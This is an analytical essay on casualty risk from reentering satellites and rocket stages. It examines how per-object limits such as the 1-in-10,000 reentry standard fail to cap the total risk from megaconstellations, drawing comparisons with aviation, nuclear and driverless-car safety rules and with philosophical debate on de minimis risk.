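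In an October 2023 letter, SpaceX called the claims in the FAA's projection "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate" (Jones, 2023, *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*). It said that its satellites burn up completely on reentry. It also complained that the study relied on a 23-year-old NASA analysis of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up (AVweb, *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*). SpaceX added that 325 Starlink satellites had come down since February 2020 without anyone finding debris. The Aerospace Corporation told ABC17 News that its team was in contact with SpaceX and others to review and update the data.

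The objection about Iridium is fair, because scaling by mass assumes that a Starlink satellite contains the same proportion of heat-resistant parts as a much older design. The lack of recovered debris is weaker evidence. The Aerospace Corporation thought that each Starlink satellite might drop three fragments of about 300 grams. For 325 satellites, that would be nearly 1,000 fragments, with about 700 probably landing in the sea and the rest scattered across the world's land. People seldom find space debris even from large objects. Between 1960 and 2021, they recovered it from fewer than 90 reentries.

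In August 2024, a 2.5-kilogram piece of aluminium turned up on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. SpaceX's engineers identified it as the lid of a modem housing from a Starlink satellite. An object of that mass reaches 15 joules of kinetic energy, NASA's threshold for injury, after falling about 60 centimetres, so the lid could easily have hurt someone.

The discovery also cast doubt on the calculations. In a published account of how it designs satellites to burn up on reentry, Starlink acknowledges that both NASA's and ESA's software had predicted that the lid would burn up. SpaceX had used the same NASA program to support its 2021 statement to the FCC that the satellites posed zero risk. The company attributes the wrong prediction partly to unusual circumstances. A rocket fault had left the satellites in an orbit that dipped to 135 kilometres, where drag was too strong for them to climb away.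 Some never made contact with the ground and did not tumble before reentry as Starlink satellites normally do. They held together to a lower altitude than the software predicted, which shielded the attached parts from some of the heat.

SpaceX says it has corrected its models and tested circuit boards in plasma chambers, which reproduce the heat of reentry. It now predicts that about 5 per cent of its V2 Mini satellite's mass could survive. About 90 per cent of the surviving material would be silicon from the solar cells, in fragments too small and slow to injure anyone. The rest includes magnetic cores from electrical components, which the company has made smaller so they land with less energy. Its design target is for no part to land with more than 3 joules of energy.

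The company has therefore gone from claiming that nothing survives to claiming that nothing dangerous survives. The new claim is more plausible, and the circuit-board tests partly support it, but the account describes no test of a whole satellite and no outside check of the results. SpaceX says the lid is the only known Starlink fragment to have survived contrary to predictions. That fragment disproves the earlier claim that nothing survives, but a single case can't show how often such failures occur.

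SpaceX also steers satellites towards open ocean, which would reduce the danger even if debris survived. It tilts their solar panels to vary the drag, and can place the point of reentry within about a tenth of an orbit. If steering worked for 98 of every 100 satellites, the FAA's figure of 0.53 casualties a year from Starlink would fall to about 0.01. The company was still working to make steering possible when the system that controls a satellite's orientation fails, and a satellite that can't be steered may be the one that breaks up in an unexpected way.

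With both measures together, SpaceX puts the casualty risk of its latest V2 Mini satellites at less than 1 in 100 million each. If that were right, the 8,386 Starlink reentries a year in the FAA's projection would cause fewer than 0.0001 casualties in total, which is within the limit for a single object. The FAA's figure for the same number of satellites is more than 6,000 times higher.

Starlink reentries are still far below the projected number. In its July 2026 status report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) lists 260 reentries in the six months to the end of May and states that its satellites pose "no calculable risk to life on the ground". It also lists four recent satellites that it could not dispose of as planned because of suspected hardware failures.

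### One small fragment per satellite

Wright, a co-author of the rocket-body study, and colleagues took a different approach to the uncertainty about what survives. Instead of estimating the amount of debris from each satellite, they asked what would happen if every satellite dropped only the smallest amount that could kill someone. Their paper, *Satellite megaconstellations and collective casualty risks*, appeared in the journal *Space Policy* in February 2026. It covers 11 constellations with a total of 73,369 satellites and finds a 40 per cent collective risk of casualties on the ground, according to David, in *Satellite megaconstellations continue to grow. Could their debris fall on us?*

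David does not specify a period for the 40 per cent, or whether it is a probability or an expected number of casualties. If it is the probability of at least one casualty, the expected number is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Divided among 73,369 satellites, this is

0.51 / 73,369 ≈ 0.000007,

or about 7 in a million per satellite. A separate calculation gives nearly the same number. A tiny fragment has a casualty area of about 0.36 square metres, the area of a person seen from above, and multiplying this by the FAA study's 0.000019 casualties per square metre also gives 7 in a million. The 40 per cent therefore probably describes what happens when every satellite falls once. If the satellites lasted five years, the risk would be about 10 per cent a year.

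Each satellite in this scenario has only a fourteenth of the risk that the 1-in-10,000 limit allows. To rule out a single small fragment, a designer would need to be very sure of the demise calculations. The lid in Saskatchewan weighed far more than the minimum.

Wright and colleagues recommend that governments require independent verification of operators' claims that their satellites will burn up completely on reentry. They also want regulators to assess the collective risk from entire constellations, and countries to move towards a fair, worldwide system of controlled reentries. Operators could also reduce the number of reentries by building fewer satellites, each with more capacity and a longer life.

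### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main estimates to expected casualties per year. For Wright and colleagues, it assumes that each satellite falls once in five years.

| Estimate | Objects | Casualty area per object | Expected casualties per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byers and colleagues, 1992–2022 | About 1,050 rocket bodies in 30 years | 10 m² | 0.005 |
| Pardini and Anselmo, 2010–2024 | 2,355 satellites, stages and large debris in 15 years | Estimated from mass | about 0.02 |
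| Pardini and Anselmo, 2024 only | The same types of object in one year | Estimated from mass | 0.05–0.1 |
| Wright and colleagues, reported by David | 73,369 constellation satellites in five years | about 0.36 m² | about 0.1 |
| FAA, 2035 | 9,818 constellation satellites in one year | about 3 m² on average | 0.6 |

These estimates all use the same basic calculation. Its population figures are fairly reliable, so they explain little of the differences between the estimates. The number of objects explains more, especially in the forecasts, because companies may never launch many of the satellites they have proposed. The FAA study also left out a Chinese constellation of 13,000 satellites for lack of information.

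The largest disagreement is over the casualty area, which depends on how much of each object survives. If each satellite in the FAA projection dropped one tiny fragment, with a casualty area of 0.36 square metres instead of about 3, the total would fall from 0.6 casualties a year to 0.07, and it would be zero if nothing dangerous survived. Estimates have varied even within The Aerospace Corporation. In 2020, Ailor put the risk from large constellations at up to one ground casualty every 10 years, a sixth of the later projection.

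Because the estimates share a method, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If debris injures fewer people than the method assumes, for example because many people are indoors, all of the estimates would be too high. They can be checked directly only against past reentries.

### A record without confirmed casualties

The Aerospace Corporation's 2021 study for the FAA identified only one person ever touched by reentering debris. A small, light fragment brushed the shoulder of Lottie Williams of Tulsa, Oklahoma, without injuring her. Pardini and Anselmo's 2026 paper reports no casualty since then. An injury in a remote place could have gone unreported, or nobody might have connected it with a spacecraft.

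This record is compatible with the estimates, under which the most likely outcome was no casualties. Byers and colleagues' figures imply an 86 per cent chance that rocket bodies would hurt nobody in 30 years. Pardini and Anselmo put the chance of no casualties from all objects between 2010 and 2024 at 72 to 76 per cent.

Over a longer period, the record does give some evidence about the size of the risk. Pardini and Anselmo calculate that the chance of no casualties during the entire space age would be less than 5 per cent if the true risk were twice their estimate, and less than 1 per cent if it were three times their estimate. These figures imply a chance of at most about 22 per cent under their central estimate. With a third of that risk, the low end of their margin of error, the chance could be around 60 per cent. If the record is complete, it therefore counts against the highest estimates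 and slightly favours a risk below the central one.

The same calculation shows how many years without a casualty it would take to cast serious doubt on the newer figures. At the 2024 estimate of 0.05 to 0.1 expected casualties a year, the chance of having had none would fall to 5 per cent after 30 to 60 years. At the FAA's projected 0.6 a year, it would fall to 5 per cent after five years.

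## Have space regulators set a limit on the total?

The original Starlink satellites each had only half the casualty risk that the 1-in-10,000 limit allows. But one full generation of the roughly 12,000 that the FCC approved in 2018 would have caused

12,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.6

expected casualties, 6,000 times the limit for one satellite. SpaceX also applied to launch another 30,000 satellites, which at the same risk would have added 1.5.

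According to the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada*, the overall risk came to light only after this approval, and SpaceX then redesigned the satellites to burn up completely. The report concludes that judging satellites one at a time is inadequate for constellations of this size. The per-satellite limit didn't require the redesign, because the original design would have met it whether there were 12,000 satellites or 120,000.

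### What the limits apply to

Since 2019, the US government's Orbital Debris Mitigation Standard Practices have included extra provisions for constellations of 100 or more satellites. One is that programmes should "limit the cumulative reentry human casualty risk from the constellation", but the practices don't say how low that risk must be or over what period to add it up. Another, as NASA described it to the UN's space committee, is that more than 90 per cent of the satellites should be disposed of successfully at the end of their missions, with a goal of 99 per cent or better. The practices cover only government systems, whereas companies proposed all 12 of the constellations in the FAA's projection for 2035.

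When the FCC approved the first Starlink satellites, companies only had to submit an estimate of the casualty risk. The FCC (2020) then rewrote its debris rules to require applicants to show a casualty risk below 0.0001 for "an individual spacecraft", according to The Aerospace Corporation's study for the FAA (2021). The FCC adopted this per-satellite limit two years after approving a constellation with 0.6 expected casualties per generation. It also invited comments at the time on further rules about casualty risk and about collision risk in systems with many satellites.

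International guidance is looser still. The Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for Space Operations Sustainability* describes how a UN committee drew on the IADC's guidelines to write its own, which the General Assembly endorsed. The UN guidelines say that surviving debris should not pose an undue risk to people or property, but they set no numerical limit. The IADC has also issued a statement of concerns about large constellations.

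| Rule or guideline | What the limit applies to | Limit on expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| US government practices | One reentering object | 0.0001 |
| US government practices, large constellations | A whole government constellation | No figure |
| FCC debris rules of 2020 | One satellite | 0.0001 |
| FAA launch and reentry licences | One flight | 0.0001 |
| IADC guidelines | One reentering object | 0.0001 |
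| UN guidelines | Surviving debris in general | No figure |

In 2021, US regulators did not collect the numbers needed to calculate a total. Neither the FCC nor the FAA required companies to state how many satellites would fall each year or what their combined risk would be, so the Aerospace Corporation had to estimate the number of reentries itself. It recommended that the FCC ask companies for yearly projections. The FAA could not easily collect the numbers because its reentry licences cover only vehicles designed to return to Earth substantially intact.

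A total needs its own limit, because a limit for a single event can't be used to judge whether a yearly total is too high. The same study compares the 0.38 casualties a year expected from SpaceX's largest proposed constellation with the 0.0001 allowed for one satellite, and it describes the totals for 2035 as exceeding typical tolerable levels by orders of magnitude. Measured against the limit for one satellite, the 0.072 casualties expected from all reentries in 2021 were already 720 times too many, and the yearly casualties from almost any activity that people repeat often would also be too many. Whether 0.38 a year is too high depends on how much yearly harm a society will accept, and none of the rules in the table sets that amount.

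### The FCC's new licensing rules

The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), adopted in July, replaces the agency's satellite licensing rules with what it calls a "licensing assembly line". If an application complies with the rules, the FCC will presume that approving it is in the public interest. Seven circumstances can lead to closer review, including a request for a waiver, foreign ownership and a need to coordinate with federal agencies. The size of the constellation is not among them, so the FCC usually won't separately review a risk that its rules don't measure. The FCC's chairman said the industry needed a framework that lets companies operate "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites".

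A licence can also cover far more reentries than the number of satellites it specifies. Most licences will now run for 20 years, and operators may replace their satellites during that time without further approval unless they make major changes. If each satellite lasts five years, a constellation of 12,000 will drop about 48,000 satellites over the term. If each satellite had the casualty risk of the original Starlink design, there would be 2.4 expected casualties under one licence and a 91 per cent chance of at least one.

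The new rules improve the data by requiring operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit to report twice a year on their reentries, close approaches and failed satellites. NASA wanted more detail, including on high-risk events and end-of-life activities, but the FCC declined to require it for now because of the burden on companies. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* (2026) shows what such a report can contain. SpaceX disposed of 260 satellites between December 2025 and May 2026, 176 of them first-generation, and had retired another 349 that had not yet come down. A regulator with these figures from every operator would know how many satellites fall each year. It would still need a reliable casualty expectation for each type of satellite to calculate the total risk, and a yearly limit to compare it with.

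The gap between individual and total risk could soon become much wider. SpaceX has applied to operate up to one million satellites as orbital data centres. If they lasted five years and all fell back to Earth, 200,000 would come down each year. With a casualty expectation of exactly 1 in 10,000 each, they would injure or kill 20 people a year on average. In 2014, the space-safety association justified its limit using a figure of one casualty in 50 years. To keep the total to that figure, each satellite's casualty expectation would have to be below 1 in 10 million.

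SpaceX's estimate for its latest V2 Mini satellites, less than 1 in 100 million, would meet even that stricter limit. But the data-centre satellites would be much heavier, at about three tonnes each, so the estimate can't be assumed to apply to them.

### Waivers and missed limits

Government agencies have often exempted their own launches from the existing rules. Byers and colleagues report that the US Air Force waived the debris practices for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018, on the grounds that replacing non-compliant rockets would cost too much. NASA granted seven waivers between 2008 and 2018, including one for a 2015 Atlas V launch with an estimated casualty risk of 1 in 600, about 17 times the limit.

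Worldwide, about 80 per cent of the rocket bodies that reentered between 2010 and 2020 exceeded the limit, because they are large and a typical one has about twice the casualty area that would comply. Some of these rockets came from countries or companies that had never accepted the limit, so not every case was a violation.

Enforcing the existing limit would greatly reduce the total risk from rocket bodies. But the total risk from satellites such as the early Starlinks can be high even if every satellite meets the limit.

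### The withdrawn rule on upper stages

In 2023 the FAA proposed a rule for commercial rockets' upper stages, which carry satellites into orbit and often stay there. It would have required launch companies to submit a disposal plan before launch and remove each stage within 25 years. According to ProPublica, the options for stages that could not burn up included a higher "disposal" orbit and a controlled descent into a broad area of ocean. The FAA argued that falling stages endanger people because they are heavy and nobody knows where they will land. It cited a SpaceX Falcon 9 stage that came down in March 2021 and dropped a tank on a farm in Washington state.

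The proposal set requirements for each launch but no limit on total risk, though it could still have reduced that risk considerably. The Aerospace Corporation estimated that launches for the large constellations would leave 113 rocket stages to reenter each year by 2035. These would cause 0.17 expected casualties a year if all of them fell uncontrolled, or 0.017 if operators brought down 90 per cent under control.

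Both numbers may be too high because they are based on a casualty area of about 80 square metres per stage, while Pardini and Anselmo's formula gives about 15 for an average stage. With 15 square metres, the first number would be about 0.03. The tenfold reduction would be the same with either area, as long as the controlled reentries succeeded.

The FAA withdrew the proposal in January 2026. It said it needed more time for research and would review the industry's cost estimates and its own authority to make such a rule. Space companies had challenged that authority in their comments. SpaceX had also argued that the proposal "grossly underestimates the costs and impacts" and overstates the benefits.

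Critics saw the withdrawal as a missed chance to control a known danger. Ewan Wright, a co-author of the rocket-body study, told ProPublica that the United States had "decided to roll the dice on a person or a plane getting hit". By his count, US companies had abandoned 41 upper stages in orbit over the previous three years, and 33 were still there. ProPublica reports no deaths from falling space debris so far but mentions a boy in China whose toe was broken, an injury missing from The Aerospace Corporation's account.

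SpaceX left 13 of 134 Falcon 9 upper stages in orbit in 2024 and 3 of 165 in 2025, a drop from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent without the rule. This suggests that the market leader didn't need a rule to improve, but it also weakens the argument that safe disposal is impractical. A rule would have mattered more for companies with less reason to improve on their own. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, says it already disposes of its stages safely, through controlled reentry or by moving them to a "graveyard" orbit. Moving a stage to a graveyard orbit protects people on the ground but leaves the stage in space.

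### Collisions within a constellation

Tests of single satellites can also miss a danger in orbit. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, estimates how many satellites a constellation can contain before its own collisions produce a growing cloud of debris. (This Lewis is an engineer at the University of Birmingham, not the risk consultant who wrote *Risk Criteria*.)

When a satellite breaks up, its fragments can destroy other satellites, which then release fragments of their own. Meanwhile, drag slowly removes the debris. Lewis assumes that each breakup produces 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy a satellite, and multiplies by 1.1 to allow for the shape of their orbits. In the basic version of the model, before any adjustment for satellites that can steer, this gives

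further breakups per breakup ≈ 123 × chance that one fragment destroys a satellite before drag removes it.

If the result is above one, each breakup causes more than one other on average, and the number of fragments eventually grows without limit. Lewis calls this a runaway environment. The chance on the right-hand side rises in proportion to the number of satellites nearby, so there is a critical number at which the result equals one. A second, lower threshold also includes collisions between whole satellites. Above it, the environment is "unstable", and the number of fragments increases until it reaches an equilibrium.

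Unlike its reentry risk to people on the ground, a satellite's collision risk depends on how many others are in orbit, so no test of one satellite in isolation can measure it. Lewis argues that regulators typically make the problem worse by treating the risk of hitting large objects as zero while a satellite can manoeuvre. They also seldom count replacement satellites on their way up or retired ones on their way down.

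Lewis adds these satellites to the model and assumes that avoidance manoeuvres prevent 99 per cent of collisions. The runaway threshold depends strongly on altitude, because thinner air removes fragments more slowly, and on the type of satellite. At 700 kilometres, it would be about 40,000 satellites of the type Amazon uses for its internet constellation, but only about 17,000 of the larger Starlink type. Cowboy Space, a US company, plans up to 20,000 satellites between 700 and 1,000 kilometres.

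Of the 16 constellations that Lewis examined, nine exceed at least one of the two thresholds. Six exceed the higher threshold and could cause a runaway environment, including SpaceX's proposed data centres and China's Guowang constellation of almost 13,000 satellites. The other three exceed only the lower threshold. The number of satellites alone is a poor guide to whether a constellation exceeds a threshold. Eutelsat Next, with 528 planned satellites, exceeds the lower threshold, while a Starlink constellation for mobile phones, with 15,000 planned, exceeds neither.

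Several of the assumptions favour the companies. Lewis places each constellation in an otherwise empty orbit and assumes that satellites make every necessary manoeuvre. But many of the satellites don't exist yet, so the study uses the mass and area of existing ones. The count of nine includes some constellations that cross a threshold only after Lewis changes these inputs. Starcloud, for example, stays below the runaway threshold if its satellites resemble its small prototype, but just exceeds it if they have twice the mass and area. The results are more reliable for constellations far above or below the thresholds. Even for those, "runaway" describes growth over unlimited time, and the model doesn't predict how soon the debris would become a serious problem.

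The study also found that the thresholds are higher if satellites can keep avoiding collisions until they reenter, instead of being switched off in a lower orbit and left to fall. The FCC is now asking for comments on whether to require this ability, and whether any requirements for the descent should apply only to constellations above a certain size.

### Adding up operators and countries

A limit on each constellation, like a limit on each launch, would not limit the total risk. Suppose a regulator allowed each constellation 0.1 expected casualties a year. In the FAA's projection for 2035, SpaceX has three constellations, with 0.39, 0.09 and 0.05 expected casualties a year. The two smaller ones would meet the limit. The largest would exceed it, but SpaceX could divide that constellation's 30,000 satellites among four licences of 7,500, each just under 0.1, without changing the total risk.

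The regulator could prevent this by applying the limit to each operator. But the projection includes nine operators, and if each used its full allowance, the total would be 0.9 casualties a year, more than the 0.61 projected without a limit per operator. To control the total, the regulator would need one risk budget for all the operators together.

Collision risk poses the same difficulty. In Lewis's model, neither of Eutelsat's two constellations exceeds the runaway threshold alone, but together they do. The model leaves out interactions between different companies' satellites, and including them would lower the thresholds further.

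National limits also leave out other countries' objects. The FAA study attributes 19 per cent of the ground risk in 2021 to US objects, 28 per cent to Chinese objects, 25 per cent to Russian objects and 28 per cent to others. For 2035 it estimates a US share of 88 per cent, which is probably too high because the study left out China's planned constellation. A share that large would suggest that US regulators could control most of the total themselves.

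A country can extend its rules to foreign operators that want to sell services there. The FCC requires them to submit the same debris information as US applicants, and the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* recommends that Canada consider reentry risk when it licenses foreign constellations. But the report also notes that if Canada's rules were too strict, Canadians could lose satellite internet while debris from the same satellites still fell on them. Uneven rules could also encourage operators to register in lenient countries. The astronomers therefore want Canada to help negotiate an international standard.

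For now, the main international rule on falling debris is the Liability Convention, which applies only after damage has happened. A state has filed a claim under it only once, after the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978. Canada spent 14 million Canadian dollars on the clean-up, claimed 6 million from the Soviet Union and settled for 3 million.

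## When can a limit on each unit be trusted?

A growing total is not in itself a reason to tighten a per-unit limit, because the benefits may grow with it. Suppose a society would pay $10 million to prevent one casualty. The expected harm from one satellite at the 1-in-10,000 limit is then worth

0.0001 × $10 million = $1,000.

A satellite is worth launching if it does more than $1,000 of good after its other costs. The next 10,000 satellites are worth launching too if each does as much good, even though together they would injure or kill one person on average. On this view, a regulator should compare one unit's harm with its benefits, regardless of the number of units. Koessler and colleagues also treat benefits as the key consideration in choosing an acceptable level of risk.

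Reentries may endanger people who don't benefit from the launches, but the risk to each person is tiny. Pardini and Anselmo (2024), in *The risk of casualties from the uncontrolled re-entry of spacecraft*, put one person's risk at about 1 in 800 billion a year, which is roughly 0.01 expected casualties divided among eight billion people. If each casualty is valued at $10 million, that risk costs each person about a thousandth of a cent a year. Even with the 0.6 casualties a year that the FAA projected for 2035, the cost would be less than a tenth of a cent, which is probably less than the benefit to anyone who ever uses a satellite weather forecast.

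This is a good defence of launching satellites, but the benefit of each extra satellite may shrink as a constellation grows, while the danger from each stays the same. The comparison also doesn't justify stopping at the per-unit limit. A design change that costs $200 and removes $1,000 of expected harm is worth making even on a satellite that already complies.

### When more units reduce the total

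Adding units can also lower total harm if they replace something more dangerous. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes its own crash figures for five US metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 per cent fewer.

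Waymo's own crash count still rises as the company expands, so it asks people to look at crashes per mile. This is reasonable if its cars replace human driving. But a taxi ride that replaces a train journey adds to the danger on the roads. If s is the share of Waymo's miles that replace human-driven miles, each million miles changes the number of injury crashes by

0.67 − 3.77 × s.

The result is negative, meaning fewer crashes overall, if s is above about 18 per cent. On these figures, Waymo would reduce injuries even if four-fifths of its miles were extra traffic.

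The comparison depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo raises to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides some independent support, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The Institute studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin.

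Satellite operators can rarely use this defence. A satellite that burns up completely may replace one that doesn't, but total reentry risk rose along with the number of reentries between 2019 and 2024.

### How aviation divides a total

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour began as a limit on all catastrophic system failures combined. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was writing safety standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that aircraft system problems caused 10 per cent of them. It concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.

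To check a design against this total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results. The authority found that onerous and somewhat impractical, so it split the total equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions:

1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a higher accident estimate but arrives at the same limit.

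The limit protects the total only if the assumed number of conditions is about right. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. A manufacturer might also try to meet the limit by describing one condition as several. The FAA prevents this by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that could produce the same condition. Its worked example has seven combinations, for a flight of two and a half hours. The most likely has a probability of 0.4 in a billion per flight-hour, well below the limit, but the seven add up to about 0.9 in a billion, barely within it.

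The FAA has other requirements besides the numerical limit. It doesn't allow designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is, except in very narrow circumstances. Where safety depends on several faults not happening together, engineers must check for common-cause failures, such as a fire or a maintenance error that disables two systems at once. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

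The FAA's verbal standard takes the size of the fleet into account. It requires that nobody should expect a catastrophic condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition at the numerical limit would occur 0.06 times on average. If the manufacturer sold 10,000 aircraft, the probability per flight-hour would be the same, but the condition would occur 0.6 times on average, and the manufacturer could hardly claim that nobody should expect it.

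However, the verbal standard covers one condition in one type of aircraft. With 100 conditions at the limit, even the smaller fleet would have six catastrophic accidents on average. The standard doesn't limit accidents across all types either. The FAA has used the same numerical values since the 1970s. It says they are not goals for the accident rate, and keeps them because safety in service is still acceptable.

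If traffic grew by 5 per cent a year, an authority would have to halve the permitted accident rate per flight-hour about every 14 years to keep the number of accidents constant.

### Limits per nuclear plant

British nuclear regulation limits the risk each plant poses to an individual. Koessler and colleagues cite the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a level of 1 in a million, below which a member of the public's risk of death is "broadly acceptable". If a country builds new plants far from existing ones, few people live close to more than one, so a limit per plant can protect each person reasonably well. The expected number of deaths nationwide would still grow with the number of plants.

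Building more reactors on the same site is different because the same neighbours are exposed to all of them. If four reactors each expose a neighbour to a one-in-a-million yearly risk, and the regulator counts each as a separate plant, all four pass as broadly acceptable, even though the neighbour's combined risk is about four in a million a year. A limit for the whole site would avoid this, as HSE's limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths does for industrial plants.

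Reentries are like reactors that share a site, because many satellites pass over the same people. Each person's risk therefore grows with the number of satellites, although it starts extremely low.

### Splitting a large risk into small ones

Some philosophers and risk analysts hold that people may ignore a small enough risk, which is called a *de minimis* risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) object in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a large risk can be made up entirely of risks that are each small enough to ignore.

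Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and 10,000 towns with 1,000 people each decide separately whether to allow it. The chance that somebody dies in any one town is only 0.1 per cent, so each council might ignore it. But if every town allows the chemical, an average of ten people would die across all the towns, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

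A lower cut-off doesn't solve this, because the number of people can always be larger. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a world of 10²⁰ people, where a one-in-a-trillion risk to each person, which seems negligible today, would kill 100 million. They conclude that any sensible cut-off must depend on the context, but it is unclear which context to use. If each town decides for itself, the towns can together ignore a near-certain death. Someone deciding for the whole population must consider everyone affected, now and later, as well as other chemicals that regulators may approve in future. Nobody can do this fully, and a cut-off that requires it no longer simplifies decisions.

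The argument against separate local decisions is convincing. The other half is weaker as practical advice, because a regulator doesn't need perfect foresight to improve on 10,000 separate decisions. A rough forecast of how many towns will use the chemical would be enough to show that deaths are likely.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks when avoiding them has no drawback. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. A committee that ignores this risk has no reason to choose the safer paint. Similarly, the reentry limit gives a designer no reason to prefer a satellite with a casualty expectation of 0.00001 over one with 0.00009 at the same price.

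The two philosophers explicitly exclude limits on which risks to accept. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects from a medicine because it is likely to help, without ignoring the risk. The reentry standard is a limit of this type, since engineers calculate the risk before anyone accepts it. It can therefore be defended by its benefits, unlike a rule for ignoring risks. But regulators do not count the risk they have accepted from one satellite when they decide on the next. Satellites that each pass can still add up to a total risk of any size, so the splitting argument applies to the way regulators use the standard.

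In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) examined how the principle works in practical risk analysis, including when knowledge is uncertain, and defended it as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied by clarifying their argument that the principle causes problems whether people apply it locally or to everyone at once.

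Smith offers a different defence in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, a reply to a later paper by the same two critics. Smith would let people ignore a possibility if it is abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. Suppose a shopper can take either of two routes, one of which passes some diplomatic buildings. On that route, there is a minute chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting urgent negotiations and causing a nuclear war. If the shopper counted this risk, it could outweigh the prices and the distance. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore it. For cases like the playground paints, Smith suggests counting the ignored risks when two options are otherwise equally good.

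A low probability alone doesn't make something abnormal in this sense. Smith gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. If someone knows only that levels are low on average, a high level in one batch of material needs no special explanation, but it does need one if the batch has passed thorough tests. By the same reasoning, if debris is known to survive reentry, a regulator couldn't ignore the chance that it hits someone just because that chance is small. If tests had shown that a satellite burns up completely, the regulator might be allowed to ignore the chance that part of it survives.

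Smith's reply doesn't discuss splitting, but the theory can be applied to it. Under the standard rules Smith adopts for ranking abnormality, the possibility that at least one of several things happens is as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. So if a regulator may ignore surviving debris from each of 10,000 tested satellites, it may also ignore the possibility that at least one of them drops debris. The decisions about each satellite and about the whole group then agree, but the regulator could be ignoring something very likely to happen. Smith's theory allows people to ignore such risks but doesn't require it, so a regulator could still choose to add them up, and should do so for large numbers of satellites.

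### Five conditions for trusting the limit

These cases suggest five conditions for relying on a per-unit limit to control the total. Each can be checked.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The limit comes from a total | The regulator has published the total and how it divided it |
| The regulator forecasts the number of units | It publishes forecasts and compares them with what happened |
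| The limit changes as the number grows | The rules state when a revision is due |
| Operators can't redefine a unit to pass | Dividing one project into several doesn't increase the risk allowed |
| The benefits reach those who bear the risk | The people at risk gain more than the risk costs them |

The reentry standard fails the first condition, because NASA's account includes no total from which the limit was derived. Even so, until recently the limit would have been low enough to keep the total within the space-safety association's figure of 0.02 a year. In 2022, 168 large spacecraft and rocket stages came down uncontrolled, according to Pardini and Anselmo. If each had been exactly at the 1-in-10,000 limit, the total would have been about 0.017.

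The actual total was higher because many objects exceeded the limit. Between 2010 and 2022, 84 per cent of the large rocket stages and 19 per cent of the large spacecraft did so. Pardini and Anselmo estimate 0.194 expected casualties from all 951 objects, about twice what full compliance would have allowed. Through 2022, better enforcement could have kept the total within the association's figure. By 2035, enforcement alone would not be enough, because the same limit would permit nearly one expected casualty a year with the 9,818 annual reentries the FAA projects.

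The forecasting condition is only partly met. The FAA made its projection for a single report to Congress, and the reentry standard doesn't require regular updates. The FCC's twice-yearly reports on past reentries will help correct a forecast but don't replace one. Regular updates matter because plans change quickly. SpaceX's proposed data centres alone could produce about 20 times as many reentries as the FAA projected.

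The limit also does not tighten as reentries become more frequent. It tightens only as the population grows, and that growth is far slower than the recent growth in reentries. Pardini and Anselmo wrote in a 2024 paper that collective limits for large constellations were still under consideration.

The FAA's limit for aircraft systems hasn't changed either, but airliners fly so many hours that a serious rise in system failures should soon show up in the accident record. Reentries have no confirmed casualties, so a rising risk would take much longer to show up in their record. Regulators therefore have a stronger reason to revise the reentry limit before the record shows a problem.

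The standard also fails the condition on redefining units, because an owner can meet the limit by splitting one satellite into several. Pardini and Anselmo calculate that in 2022 an object reached the limit with a casualty area of between 4 and 11 square metres, depending on its orbit. By the formula from their later work, a two-tonne satellite has a casualty area of about 18 square metres, so it would fail in any orbit. Suppose its owner replaces it with ten 200-kilogram satellites that do the same job. Each has a casualty area of about 3 square metres and passes in any orbit, but their combined area is 31 square metres, which raises the total risk by about 75 per cent.

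NASA already prevents a similar trick within one satellite by adding up the casualty areas of all the dangerous fragments. A regulator could likewise add up the risks from all the satellites in a project.

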